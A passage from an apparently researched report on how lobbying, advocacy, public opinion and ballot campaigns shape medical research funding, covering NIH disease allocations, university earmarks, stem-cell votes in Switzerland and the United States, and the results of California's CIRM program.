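Advocacy also changed the arguments about which diseases deserved money. AIDS eventually received more than any other disease, and advocates for other diseases complained that theirs received fewer "dollars per death". The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* reports that as early as 1984, the breast cancer advocate Rose Kushner pointed out that NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. Politicians liked the measure because it seemed simple and fair, and they pressed NIH to use it, although NIH officials preferred scientific criteria.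 Best found that funding followed deaths more closely over time.

Other researchers have found little sign that funding closely matches the harm diseases do. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011) reports that the two were no better aligned than ten years earlier, and *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. These findings don't directly contradict Best, because they use broader measures of harm, which can include years lived with a disability, and because a weak link can grow stronger and still be weak.

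Lung and liver cancer received smaller funding increases than expected from their death tolls and advocacy, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* Many people connect these cancers with smoking, drinking or hepatitis. Best argued that once politicians thought of patients as the people they were paying to help, it mattered more whether those patients seemed to deserve it. Pancreatic cancer is at a disadvantage because most patients die before they can do much lobbying.

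Best also found that money shifted away from diseases that mainly affect women or Black Americans, such as cervical cancer and sickle cell anemia, with breast cancer the main exception. By contrast, Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* that NIH spent more on diseases with higher death rates among Black Americans than among white Americans, after allowing for total deaths, medical spending and scientific publications. Their study covered 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019 and found no consistent preference for men's or women's diseases.

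The difference may come from the methods. Best asked how the distribution changed as advocacy spread. Cabral and colleagues mostly compared diseases with one another, so an expensive program that began long ago, such as the one for AIDS, counts in their result every year. They also didn't include lobbying as a possible explanation. Their study is therefore better evidence of where the money goes than of whether advocates influenced that.

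### From a committee report to a grant

Deepak Hegde of New York University and Bhaven Sampat of Columbia University traced the steps from lobbying to research grants in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), using data on 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. Their equations resemble the one above, but most of the variables are logarithms, so the results describe percentage changes.

The first step links lobbying to soft earmarks, which are passages in congressional reports. When lobbying for a disease rose, the number of these passages tended to rise the next year. Based on the coefficient in Hegde and Sampat's online appendix, doubling a substantial lobbying budget is associated with about 0.17 more passages, or one more for every six diseases whose advocates double their budgets. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to one for every three diseases.

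In the second step, NIH responds to the passages. Hegde and Sampat found no clear link between soft earmarks and grants for projects that scientists propose on their own initiative, which make up most of NIH's grants. They did find a link with grants for which NIH had invited proposals on a particular subject. These make up less than a third of NIH's grants, but in the sample they averaged $2.1 million, about twice as much as unsolicited grants. Once the equation included soft earmarks, lobbying had no measurable link of its own with funding, which suggests that any influence lobbyists had on NIH came through Congress.

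The coefficient is 0.165 for solicited grants (standard error 0.060) and 0.047 for unsolicited grants (standard error 0.043). The true coefficient for unsolicited grants could be zero, but it could also be large enough to matter, so the contrast between the two kinds of grant is less sharp than it sounds.

Lobbying and soft earmarks had a modest total effect, accounting for between 3 and 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*.

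The link between lobbying and funding was also stronger for diseases with greater scientific opportunity, which Hegde and Sampat measured partly by counting publications. Papers on one group of digestive-tract tumors, for example, rose from 6 in 2003 to 311 in 2006. An advocate for such a disease can point Congress to recent discoveries and NIH to scientists who are ready to apply for grants. The finding gives some support to the proposed condition that a field needs institutions ready to spend the money. That condition had little apparent effect on ballot votes.

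### Universities and the right committee seat

Universities have lobbied for hard earmarks, sums that Congress reserves for a named institution without peer review. The practice began in the late 1970s, when Tufts University hired two lobbyists to help it get a nutrition center. These earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, about a tenth of federal money for university research.

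De Figueiredo and Silverman (2002), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, studied 2,382 colleges and universities from 1997 to 1999. Universities are convenient to study because they can't give money to candidates, so lobbying is nearly their only political tool, and because each earmark has a dollar amount and a recipient. The universities that lobbied spent an average of about $126,000 a year and received $1.92 million in earmarks, or about $15 for every dollar spent on lobbying.

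But the return depended on who represented the university in Congress. If neither its senators nor its representative sat on an appropriations committee, the return was roughly zero. With a senator on the committee, the average return was $11 to $17 per dollar spent on lobbying, and with a House member it was $20 to $36.

Reported returns on lobbying, such as 25 to 1, are averages, and the next dollar brought much less. A university that already lobbied at the average level could expect about $1.29 in earmarks from one more dollar of lobbying if it had a House member on the committee, and $1.00 if it had a senator. In the published version (2006), De Figueiredo and Silverman found that 10 percent more lobbying brought 2.8 percent more in earmarks for universities with a House member on the committee and 3.5 percent more for those with a senator.

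Universities that are likely to win earmarks may lobby more, so de Figueiredo and Silverman also used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects lobbying but has no other connection to the earmark. One was the overhead rate, the percentage that the government adds to a university's grants for buildings and administration. A higher rate makes an earmark more valuable to the university, but legislators are unlikely to know the rate. The other instrument, the previous year's lobbying, is less convincing. Congressional staff told them that requests start over each year, but a university with a well-connected president may lobby heavily and win earmarks year after year.

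Changes in committee membership are easier to interpret, though there were only a few. North Carolina lost its seat on the Senate committee after the 1998 election. Its universities lobbied much more the next year, but their earmarks fell by half. Arizona gained a seat, and average earmarks there rose by 41 percent while lobbying stayed level. In Arkansas, however, earmarks rose after the state lost its seat.

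Congress later suspended earmarks for ten years, then revived them. In 2024, universities received about 20 percent of $650 million in science earmarks, according to Times Higher Education's *US universities ride revival congressional earmark funding*.

This evidence suggests that, for campaigns in Congress, support from a legislator with power over the budget should be added to the six proposed conditions. Senator Harkin, who found the Army money for breast cancer research, was on the Senate Appropriations Committee.

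### Lobbying that follows the money

In these studies, lobbying comes a year before the funding, but that doesn't prove the lobbying caused it. A group that expects NIH to start a new program has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist the year before.

Hegde and Sampat also examined what predicts lobbying. Ten percent more deaths from a disease were associated with about half a percent more lobbying the next year. Lobbying also rose slightly after an increase in publications, while past NIH grants made almost no difference. This is some evidence that groups weren't simply spending in response to earlier grants. The results do less to rule out a response to scientific promise, because publications appear only after a discovery, and patients and NIH officials may hear of it sooner.

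Threats to funding can also lead universities to lobby more. In 2025, as the Trump administration froze and cut research grants, Northwestern University raised its lobbying spending more than fivefold and Columbia more than tripled its own, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell's federal lobbying surges amid Trump administration pressure on higher education* (2025). The Cavalier Daily's *Inside the University's growing federal lobbying program* (2026) reported that the University of Virginia spent about 25 percent more on lobbying than in each of the previous two years. An analysis that overlooked this reverse causation could conclude that lobbying reduces universities' funding. Reverse causation can therefore make lobbying look either more or less effective than it is.

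A growing budget can also make lobbying look more effective than it is. If NIH's budget rises by 10 percent and every disease keeps its share, a disease with $200 million gains $20 million and a disease with $10 million gains $1 million. An equation in dollars that assumes the same yearly increase for every disease can't account for this difference. If the groups for the bigger disease were also lobbying more in those years, they will seem to have won money that would have arrived anyway. Using percentage changes largely avoids the problem, but a dollar estimate such as $25,000 in funding per $1,000 of lobbying may be affected.

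*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (2021) found that the best predictor of what 46 diseases received in 2019 was what they had received 11 years earlier. Once past funding was taken into account, the harm a disease did was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Lobbyists who want a large change within a few years are working against this pattern.

The effect of political pressure on research budgets is easiest to measure when the pressure changes for reasons unrelated to science. *The Birth of the Congressional Clinic* (Godefroy, 2018) comes close to this by using changes in the membership of the House subcommittee that drafts the NIH budget. When new members join after an election, diseases common in their districts are better represented on the subcommittee, although nothing about the diseases or the research has changed. Godefroy used death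 rates from a single year, 1989, for the whole period from 1985 to 2002, so that changes in death rates would not be mistaken for changes in representation.

When the years of life lost to a disease in the members' districts rose by 1 percent, NIH's funding for clinical research on it rose by 0.8 to 1.1 percent. Funding for basic research did not clearly change, which fits Hegde and Sampat's finding that politics affects only part of NIH's spending. Although Godefroy had only 13 broad disease categories and measured legislators' power, not lobbying, his result is the best evidence here that politics itself can move research money between diseases.

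Legislators don't always get the research money they ask for. Godefroy quotes a former NIH director, Harold Varmus, who recalled that Representative Nancy Pelosi once telephoned to ask for another $50 million for AIDS research and that he politely declined.

### Does lobbying distort science?

In 2008 Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill to spend $888 million over five years on pancreatic cancer research and awareness. A friend with the disease had visited her office, and when she asked why nobody had come to her about it before, he answered, "because they're dead." *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics* (Hughes, 2013) reports that the bill was close to passing in 2012 when scientists objected that it undermined NIH's authority. Its sponsors removed the reserved money and widened the bill to cover other hard-to-treat cancers, and Congress passed it. Varmus, by then the director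 of the National Cancer Institute, called the original version a "slippery slope" because every other group would want the same.

Scientists argued that pancreatic cancer got less money partly because it was harder to study. It causes few symptoms until late, so researchers can't easily follow its early course. They also argued that discoveries about one cancer may help with another. Advocates replied that NIH spends public money and should respond to the public, and that patients notice problems laboratory scientists don't think about.

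Hegde and Sampat leaned toward the view that lobbying informs officials. If lobbying works better where the science is promising, it may be directing officials' attention to good opportunities. But the same pattern would appear if advocates pushed hardest where they expected to win, or if NIH ignored requests that made no scientific sense. NIH scientists probably knew about most of the promising discoveries already. Few legislators follow research on rare diseases, so they are more likely to have learned something from the lobbyists.

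The university earmarks look more like distortion. A seat on an appropriations committee has no connection with the quality of a university's research. Each additional top-ranked department was associated with about $50,000 less in earmarks, though strong universities may have preferred to compete for grants. Supporters of earmarks argued that peer review concentrates money in a few elite institutions. That is a reason to spread the money more widely, but not to allocate it by committee seat.

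For diseases, the information view explains only part of the pattern. Lobbyists may have sped up research that was ready to advance. But advocacy also moved money because pancreatic cancer patients die quickly and because people blame lung cancer patients for smoking, and neither fact gives any information about the science. The damage was probably limited because NIH continued to award most of its grants by other means.

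### From accepted diseases to contested fields

*Common Enemies* (Best, 2019) describes disease campaigns as battles that Americans can agree to fight, and finds that they tend to avoid controversial goals, with AIDS the exception. Members of Congress also view disease advocates more favorably than other lobbyists because the advocates don't profit from the research, according to Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012). A company that lobbies for research it hopes to sell can't expect the same treatment.

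The standard equation has no term for opponents because research on rare diseases has hardly any, but embryonic stem-cell and firearm research have many. If supporters of a contested field double their lobbying, their opponents may do the same, and the net effect could be zero. Best's results for lung and liver cancer are probably the closest available guide. Nobody was lobbying Congress against research on these cancers, but stigma still held back their funding after she allowed for advocacy.

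A soft earmark can't override a prohibition, so under the Dickey-Wicker rider, report language could not have made NIH pay for extracting cells from embryos. Soft earmarks suit neglected fields better, because NIH is free to fund those fields. A sentence in a report may be enough to make NIH invite proposals. This should be easier if the field already has scientists who can write good ones.

The studies also come mostly from years of rising budgets. Best (2019) found in *Budget Battles* that disease campaigns did best when NIH's budget was growing, and that they rarely took money from one another. In earlier work, Best found that one group's gains spilled over to other diseases, apparently because each new group gave Congress another reason to raise the total. When the budget is flat or shrinking, a new field has to take money from existing recipients. Legislators may then find it easiest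 to refuse the field that brings them angry letters.

A similar regression for contested fields would need far more cases than exist. Congress cut off funding for firearm research once and restored it once, more than two decades later. The lobbying, the school shootings and the 2018 election all came before Congress restored the funding, and a statistician cannot separate their effects from a single reversal.

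## Surveys and voting records on stem-cell research

Few people lobby NIH, but millions have voted on stem-cell research and thousands have answered survey questions about it. Their votes and answers show what influences individuals, and why a popular field can still lose a vote on its funding.

### Switzerland's vote of 2004

In 2004 Swiss citizens voted on a law to regulate embryonic stem-cell research under fairly liberal rules. The government and a majority of parliament supported the law, while an opposing committee wanted to ban the research. A majority of voters in each of the 26 cantons, the country's states, accepted it.

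The lower house of parliament records each member's final vote electronically, and researchers survey a sample of citizens after every national vote. Stadelmann and Torgler combined the votes of 160 members with the answers of 471 citizens who had voted on the same law. They estimated how much less likely a member was to vote yes than a citizen of the same age and sex in the same constituency. Comparing people within constituencies matters because some cantons are more conservative than others, and some have many research companies.

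Members were about 12 percentage points less likely than citizens to support the law. The gap ranged from 9 to 14 points in other versions of the calculation. Because the sample was small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 points.

Party affiliation predicted most of the members' votes. Liberals were roughly 50 points more likely to vote yes than Christian Democrats, and Greens were about 40 points less likely. The conservative right also supported the law more than the Christian Democrats did, so the vote did not divide left from right as it did in the United States. Among citizens, both party and religious practice mattered. Those who seldom or never went to church were 15 to 20 points more likely to vote yes. Being Catholic, income and a university education made no clear difference.

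The Swiss referendum is better evidence than a poll because citizens and their representatives decided on the same text. The citizens' decision was binding, and they had received a booklet containing the text of the law and arguments about it. When a poll finds that the public is more supportive than its representatives, the two groups have usually answered different questions. The representatives voted on a bill with dozens of details, while the public reacted to a sentence read over the telephone.

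The comparison still relies on citizens to report their votes truthfully. Some people falsely claim afterwards to have backed the winning side, which would make the gap look larger than it was. Members also voted before the referendum campaign and citizens after it, so the campaign may have persuaded some citizens who at first shared their representatives' doubts.

Klein's victory in California fits the Swiss finding that voters were more supportive of stem-cell research than legislators. In New Jersey, however, legislators were more supportive than voters. New Jersey's voters had to decide whether the state should go into debt, a question the Swiss did not face.

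### Party, religion and beliefs about science

The largest body of American evidence comes from eight telephone surveys that Virginia Commonwealth University ran between 2002 and 2010. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* (Nisbet and Markowitz, 2014) combines the answers of 8,015 adults. The surveys asked how strongly people favored or opposed "medical research that uses stem cells from human embryos." Only 15 to 26 percent of the people contacted took part, but the results are weighted to match the adult population.

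Respondents also said how far they agreed with four statements about science. Two measured optimism (research is essential for improving lives, and new medical technology helps people live longer and better). The other two measured reservations (science pays too little attention to society's moral values, and it has created as many problems as solutions). Nisbet and Markowitz used the answers to sort respondents into four groups.

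| Group | Optimism | Reservations | Share of adults | In favor of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | High | Low | 36% | 74% |
| Disengaged | Low | Low | 16% | 59% |
| Conflicted | High | High | 25% | 53% |
| Pessimists | Low | High | 23% | 39% |

The groups did not follow party lines. Republicans made up 30 percent of both the optimists and the pessimists.

Nisbet and Markowitz then tested how much these beliefs added to other explanations. They started with a model that predicted support from religion, views on abortion, political ideology and education. Its predictions scored 0.327 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding party raised the score only to 0.333, but adding the beliefs about science raised it to 0.387. They concluded that these beliefs influenced opinion more than party, religion or views on abortion did.

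The conclusion that beliefs about science matter most is probably too strong. Party was added to the model after ideology, religion and abortion, which already account for much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats. The effects of beliefs about science also look large because their coefficients compare people at opposite ends of the scale, and few people are at either end. A more typical difference of one standard deviation in reservations about science changes support by about 0.25 units in the model, compared with about 0.26 for religious belief. The argument is also somewhat circular, because a person might say that science neglects moral values because scientists destroy embryos. The surveys do show that beliefs about science matter in addition to party and religion.

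The influence of party also changed over time. From 2001 to 2003, when Republican leaders disagreed about funding the research, surveys showed no clear effect of party after controlling for religion. Democrats then made stem cells an issue in the 2004 presidential election. Among 425 registered voters interviewed in both September and October, the share who knew that John Kerry favored federal funding rose from 43 to 68 percent. The gap between Republicans and Democrats widened after the election. College graduates had already been divided by party in 2002, and now other voters were too.

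Supporters can unite their opponents by accident, in which case the proposed condition that opposition be weak or divided may no longer hold. Turning a research field into a party issue may help in a Democratic state like California, but it makes the next campaign harder in a Republican-controlled state.

Explaining the science seems to do little to change opinions about stem-cell research. Miller (2008) reports in *Scientific information largely ignored when forming opinions about stem cell research* that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found scientific knowledge had almost no effect on many people's views of the field. In the Virginia surveys, reservations about science reduced support more among college graduates than among other people. A campaign that uses more facts to win over people with these reservations may therefore find the best educated of them hardest to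 persuade.

### A duty to cure and a duty to protect

Both sides made moral arguments. Supporters spoke of scientists racing to find a cure and of a duty to help patients. According to First Things' *Stem Cells*, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, John Edwards, said in 2004 that people like Christopher Reeve would "get up out of that wheelchair and walk again". Opponents accused scientists of playing God, invoked *Frankenstein* and *Brave New World*, and appealed to the sanctity of human life.

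The case for cures weighs benefits, so it is stronger if the research could help more patients. The number of patients doesn't affect the case for embryos, which sets a limit on what anyone may do to obtain a benefit. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* complained that senators who described their constituents' suffering had missed the question of what an embryo is, since nobody disputed the duty to relieve suffering. A supporter can address that objection by arguing that a five-day-old embryo has no brain or feelings and does not have the moral standing of a patient, but this argument is much less appealing in an advertisement than Michael J. Fox.

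Major newspapers and television networks mostly favored the argument for cures. They emphasized scientific progress and quoted far more supporters of the research than opponents, according to Nisbet and Markowitz. In *How Words Do the Work of Politics*, Clifford and Jerit (2013) studied 12 years of coverage in The New York Times and found that the two sides used distinct moral language.

Survey questions can contain the same arguments. In one questionnaire, reproduced in *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research*, Americans and Canadians were told about breakthroughs in understanding diabetes, multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease before being asked for their opinion. The 2004 survey about the presidential candidates described "stem cell research which involves the destruction of living embryos." The first wording resembles a supporter's leaflet and the second an opponent's.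 They would probably produce different levels of support, but these surveys cannot show how large the difference is because the two wordings were not put to comparable groups.

Experiments suggest that a single exposure to a frame changes little. Stewart (2013), in *The Influence of News Frames and Science Background on Attributions*, varied how news stories presented stem-cell research and found no effect on how ethical students thought it was. Field of study mattered more, with science majors rating embryonic research as more ethical than other students did. When the story was about economic prospects, students outside the sciences found the research less credible than science majors did, which suggests a small risk for campaigns that promise taxpayers a profit. In an earlier experiment, Stewart, Dickerson and Hotchkiss (2009), in *Beliefs about science and news frames in audience evaluations*,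 found that people who considered science neutral toward religion and morality rated embryonic research as more ethical and more useful.

*President's power to frame stem cell views limited* (2010) examined the three years before President Bush vetoed a bill to relax his stem-cell restrictions. It found that his view of the issue did not pass down to news coverage and the public.

Campaign messages may still work, since a voter may see the same advertisement every night for two months, while a student reads only one story. Messages may also work by connecting an issue to a concern people already have, as Clifford, Jerit and two colleagues argued in *Moral Concerns and Policy Attitudes* after comparing stem-cell coverage with people's moral concerns. If so, a campaign's best message would depend on which voters it still needs to persuade.

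### Whether money moves votes

For decades, political scientists believed that money could defeat a ballot measure but not pass one. *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2010) applied the usual method to 329 California measures from 1976 to 2004 and got the same result. Spending against a measure reduced its chances of passing, and spending in favor seemed to have no effect.

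They argued that this result was misleading because sponsors spend most when they risk losing. Polls on 34 initiatives supported this, with supporters spending about $250,000 more for each percentage point closer to an even split. Supporters of a popular measure may win cheaply while those of a struggling one spend millions and lose, which makes the money look useless even if it won votes.

To correct for this, de Figueiredo and colleagues looked only at the 137 measures that citizens had put on the ballot. As in the study of university earmarks, they used instrumental variables, in this case the benefits and costs that each measure would bring to particular industries. They estimated that an extra $100,000 spent in favor, in early-1980s dollars, raised a typical initiative's chance of passing by about 1.4 percentage points, while the same amount spent against it lowered the chance by about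 1.9 points. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable.

Their example of successful spending was Proposition 71, which led by only 45 to 42 percent in an early Field Poll. Based on the imbalance in money and other features of the measure, their model gave it a 91 percent chance of winning. It gained support during the campaign, which was unusual because most initiatives lose support even when their supporters have more money than their opponents. On average, support fell from 55 to 50 percent for initiatives whose supporters had more than twice their opponents' money, and from 51 to 40 percent for those whose supporters had less than half as much as their opponents.

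For several reasons, this may not apply to research bonds. The method assumes that benefits to an industry affect the vote only through campaign money, but voters may dislike a measure because it obviously helps one industry. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledged that their model poorly predicted the money raised when a wealthy individual paid for the campaign, as Klein and Michelson did. And neither side's spending had a clear effect on measures that were on the ballot in presidential election years, as both of Klein's were.

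Studies of advertising avoid some of these problems. *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (Stratmann, 2006) compared television advertising across California counties and found that both sides' advertisements affected the vote. *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps* (Aspuru and Navarro, 2023) used the fact that some counties get their television from a neighboring state, so their residents see fewer advertisements about their own state's measures. Lassen County in California, for example, belongs to the television market of Reno, Nevada. Across the 50 measures with the most television advertising from 2010 to 2020, a lead of 1,000 advertisements added roughly one percentage point to a side's margin.

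That is a small effect, but Proposition 14 won by only 2.2 points, and almost nobody paid to oppose it. A modest advertising campaign against it might have defeated it.

Money also has some effect in Switzerland, where the law bans political advertisements on television and radio and the government openly takes sides. *Can't buy me votes?* (Jaquet, Sciarini and Gava, 2021) estimated campaign spending from newspaper advertisements in 323 national votes and studied 60 of them canton by canton. In those 60 votes, an extra 1,000 francs in a canton gained the government's side about 0.05 percentage points and its challengers about 0.09. The challengers usually had less money, so each franc may have done more to make them known.

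The general studies therefore support the idea that a campaign needs a committed sponsor. But they also show that spending against a measure works at least as well as spending for it, which suggests that California's research campaigns gained a lot from having no rich opponents.

### Why a poll on research can mislead

Averaged over the four groups in the Virginia surveys, about 58 percent of American adults favored embryonic stem-cell research. A bond to pay for the research could still fail. It would do so if everyone who opposes the research voted against the bond and one in seven supporters of the research did too.

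People who support stem-cell research may still oppose a state measure to fund it. Some may think that companies should pay for the research. Others may prefer federal funding, or may accept a state appropriation but not 30 years of debt. Others may object to the agency that would hand out the money, as the Center for Genetics and Society did in 2004. All of these people would count as supporters in a survey that covered only the research.

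Opponents can also combine their objections. In New Jersey, anti-tax conservatives and Catholic opponents found a single message that covered both the debt and the moral objection, according to an analysis on Big Think. Voters who shared only one of these concerns still had a reason to vote no.

Polls can also understate voters' willingness to fund contested research. In surveys from 2002 onward, fewer than half of Americans favored therapeutic cloning, yet Californians voted to pay for it when Proposition 71 combined it with other stem-cell research and the hope of cures.

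Advocates learn more from a poll that uses the actual ballot wording, states the cost and asks people who are likely to vote. Reading respondents the opponents' best argument first also helps. Even then, an early lead may not last. Supporters in New Jersey lost a 21-point lead.

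## What the state stem-cell programs delivered

Supporters of Proposition 71 told Californians in 2004 that stem-cell research would cure common diseases and more than pay for itself. By the spring of 2026, CIRM, the state agency the measure created, had awarded about $5 billion. Federal regulators had just approved the first treatment that CIRM counts as its own, for a disease so rare that only a few hundred people in the world might need it.

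### The promised return

The campaign took its main financial promise from an economic study. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the campaign's brochure promised voters a return of at least 236 percent and put the benefit at up to $12.6 billion in new state revenue and health care savings while the state repaid the bonds.

The brochure gave voters $12.6 billion as the maximum benefit and 236 percent as the minimum return. But $12.6 billion is 236 percent of about $5.3 billion, which is close to what the state expected to pay for the bonds with interest. The 236 percent was therefore probably the study's highest estimate, not its lowest. It also seems to be the benefits divided by the cost. Returns are normally calculated after subtracting the cost, which would make this one 136 percent.

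Supporters had also commissioned a prediction of up to $1.1 billion in royalties, according to Capitol Weekly's *State stem cell agency's first royalties*. That was less than a tenth of the $12.6 billion best case, and the rest depended on extra tax revenue and cheaper health care. The state would save on health care only if the research produced treatments within about 30 years and those treatments cost less than the care they replaced. New cell and gene therapies often cost far more than existing care at first, though a lasting cure may save money over a patient's lifetime.

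### Grants, trials and an approved therapy

CIRM received $7.7 billion for grants from its two bonds and other income, and had awarded $5.03 billion of it by the spring of 2026, according to Lewis's *FY 26-27 Research Budget* (2026). CIRM's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts $4.6 billion approved by June 2025, but its *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) counts about $4.22 billion six months later, with $3.62 billion paid out. The $4.22 billion total may leave out grants that CIRM approved and later canceled or reduced.

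In June 2026, CIRM's board approved a research budget of $662 million for the next year, the largest in the agency's history (CIRM, 2026). About $200 million of it is for education and training. CIRM does not always spend its full budget. In fiscal 2025, it committed $308 million of a planned $458 million (Lewis, 2025, *Budget Presentation*).

By June 2025 CIRM had supported 116 clinical trials with more than 4,300 participants. The average of about 37 people per trial suggests that most were early safety tests. CIRM had also helped train more than 4,600 students, postdoctoral researchers and clinical fellows. Voters in 2004 heard much less about training than about cures, but trained scientists are useful even if a particular treatment fails.

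The approved therapy, Kresladi, treats severe leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I, an inherited disease that leaves children unable to fight infections. Doctors take a child's own blood-forming stem cells, correct the faulty gene and return the cells. All nine children in the trial were alive a year after treatment, according to CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026). CIRM paid $5.9 million for the trial site at UCLA, which treated six of the children. Sites in London and Madrid treated the other three.

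Rocket Pharmaceuticals, a New Jersey company, sponsored the treatment, which might have reached patients without CIRM's money, though probably later. Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy* described three siblings who were born with the disease, were treated at UCLA in 2020 and now lead normal lives. The program has plainly been worthwhile for them, but Kresladi will do almost nothing for the half of California's families that the campaign said could benefit.

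The number of approved therapies credited to CIRM depends on how much it must have contributed to each. In 2020 Scientific American's *Billions of Dollars for Stem Cell Research Institute On California's November Ballot* reported that two approved drugs, one for leukemia and one for scarring of the bone marrow, had received some help from the agency. Jeff Sheehy, a member of CIRM's board, thought it was a stretch for the agency to take credit for them. CIRM had funded the scientist whose laboratory discovered the drugs, but had no rights to them. It evidently now uses a stricter standard, since it calls Kresladi its first approved therapy.

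A second approval seemed possible in 2026. CIRM had put $3.4 million into deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. In November the FDA rejected it for the second time, according to BioSpace's *Capricor's regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. The FDA said that unauthorized changes to the analysis plan and breaches of blinding had made the trial data unreliable. Capricor's chief executive disputes this and says an outside audit found no manipulation, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a 'fair shake'*.

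One approval in 21 years is a poor result by the campaign's standard, which was unrealistic. In 2010 the Stanford neurosurgeon Gary Steinberg had a $20 million CIRM grant for a stroke treatment that worked in mice. He expected four years of animal safety studies and then years of human trials, so even a successful treatment might be a decade away. Few stem-cell therapies have reached routine use anywhere, according to *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* (Trinh and Turner, 2025). CIRM may have chosen its projects about as well as other funders did, in a field that its supporters had oversold.

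Some patients have also benefited from treatments that the FDA has not approved. CIRM told Scientific American in 2020 that one experimental therapy had cured 50 children of "bubble baby" disease, another inherited immune disorder.

### What the state got back

By the start of 2022, discoveries funded by CIRM had earned the state only $557,292 in royalties. Stanford later paid the state $15.6 million in royalties, following Gilead Sciences' $4.7 billion purchase of Forty Seven, a company developing a cancer drug. Irving Weissman, the scientist behind Forty Seven, had campaigned for Proposition 71. CIRM had given the company $15 million and Weissman's Stanford research another $30 million. By 2020 the sale had brought Stanford $67 million and Weissman himself $191 million, which was about 12 times the royalties the state later received.

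The state did better than the comparison suggests. Forty Seven also repaid its grants with interest, which came to $21.2 million. With the royalties, California recovered nearly $37 million of the $45 million it had spent, even though the drug had not reached the market. Sheehy still argued that the state should be able to own shares in the companies it supports, as a venture capitalist does. CIRM prefers terms that encourage companies to develop treatments. Tougher terms might have earned the state more from Forty Seven but driven away companies with less promising drugs.

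CIRM received no royalties in the year to June 2024, according to its *Independent Auditor's Reports, Management's Discussion and Analysis, Basic Financial Statements*. Its total by then was roughly $16 million, or about 1.5 percent of the $1.1 billion that supporters had said the state could earn. Royalties could still grow, because drugs earn most of their money after approval. But they will no longer help repay the bonds. Since Proposition 14 passed in 2020, the state has had to spend royalties on helping patients who cannot afford CIRM-funded treatments, according to the California Department of Finance. This is a reasonable use of the money, but it gives up one of the ways the research was supposed to pay for itself.

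Supporters can point to larger economic effects from CIRM, which a 2019 University of Southern California study put at $10.7 billion in economic activity and more than 56,000 jobs. *Another $5.5 Billion for the California Stem Cell Agency*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that critics said some of this growth would have occurred anyway. The state also collects only a small part of economic activity in taxes. Spending $3 billion on bridges would have created jobs too, so the study is more useful for showing where the money went than for deciding whether stem cells were the best use of it.

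CIRM paid for a second study in 2019, which estimated that innovative cures could be worth almost $900 billion to society by 2050, or $175 billion on more modest assumptions. The estimate covered cures in general and did not show how many would depend on CIRM.

### Scientific papers in four states

Hillary Alberta, Aaron Levine and three colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether state money had affected stem-cell research. They collected American papers on human embryonic stem cells and on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells. For California, Connecticut, Maryland and New York, they calculated the share of these papers with at least one author in the state and compared it with the state's share of papers in other fields, such as cancer. If California's biologists had become more productive in general, the state's share of cancer papers should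 also have been high.

Georgia Tech reported that California authors appeared on 42 percent of the stem-cell papers and 18 percent of the cancer papers published in 2012 and 2013. Connecticut also produced more stem-cell papers than its record in other fields would predict, but Maryland and New York did not.

| State | Public money | Grants for human embryonic stem cells, to 2009 | Stem-cell papers compared with other fields |
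|---|---|---|---|
| California | $3 billion over ten years | 75% | Much larger share |
| Connecticut | $100 million over ten years | 97% | Larger share |
| Maryland | Set each year, starting at $15 million | – | Similar share |
| New York | $600 million promised | 21% | Similar share |

Not all of California's lead came from CIRM. SSTI, an organization that follows state science policy, reported that the state already had about 25 percent of the papers in 2002 and 2003. Its share reached about 40 percent by 2008 and stayed there. The state sold its first bonds in October 2007, and papers usually take a year or more to appear after a grant, so most of the rise came before the bond money could have produced many papers. CIRM's early training grants and the governor's loan may explain some of it. Scientists may also have moved to California or changed fields after the vote because they expected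 grants.

The papers' acknowledgments are a second kind of evidence. About 55 percent of the California papers and 67 percent of the Connecticut papers credited state money. About 3 percent of all the papers in the data credited Maryland's program, and about 3 percent credited New York's. The comparable figure for California is roughly 23 percent, because California produced 42 percent of all the papers and 55 percent of those credited state money. The contrast is therefore large, but smaller than it first appears. A paper that credited a grant might also have been written without it.

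Connecticut committed a sixth of what New York promised and had the clearer result, so spending alone does not explain which states gained. Connecticut concentrated on the contested research and started from almost nothing, so even a few new laboratories made a visible difference. New York started later and spread its money over more kinds of stem-cell research. Alberta and her colleagues suggested that California and Connecticut benefited from being first. Levine added that New York and Maryland may have done well just to keep their share while other states were spending heavily.

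A later study, *State performance in pluripotent and adult stem cell research, 2009-2016* (2018), found unusually strong results in California, Connecticut, Maryland, Wisconsin and Massachusetts. Maryland's program may have needed more time to show results. Wisconsin and Massachusetts were not among the six states with dedicated stem-cell grant programs in Levine's database. Wisconsin had a head start because scientists there were among the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells. A state can evidently become strong in the field without a large dedicated fund, though California's fund may still have helped.

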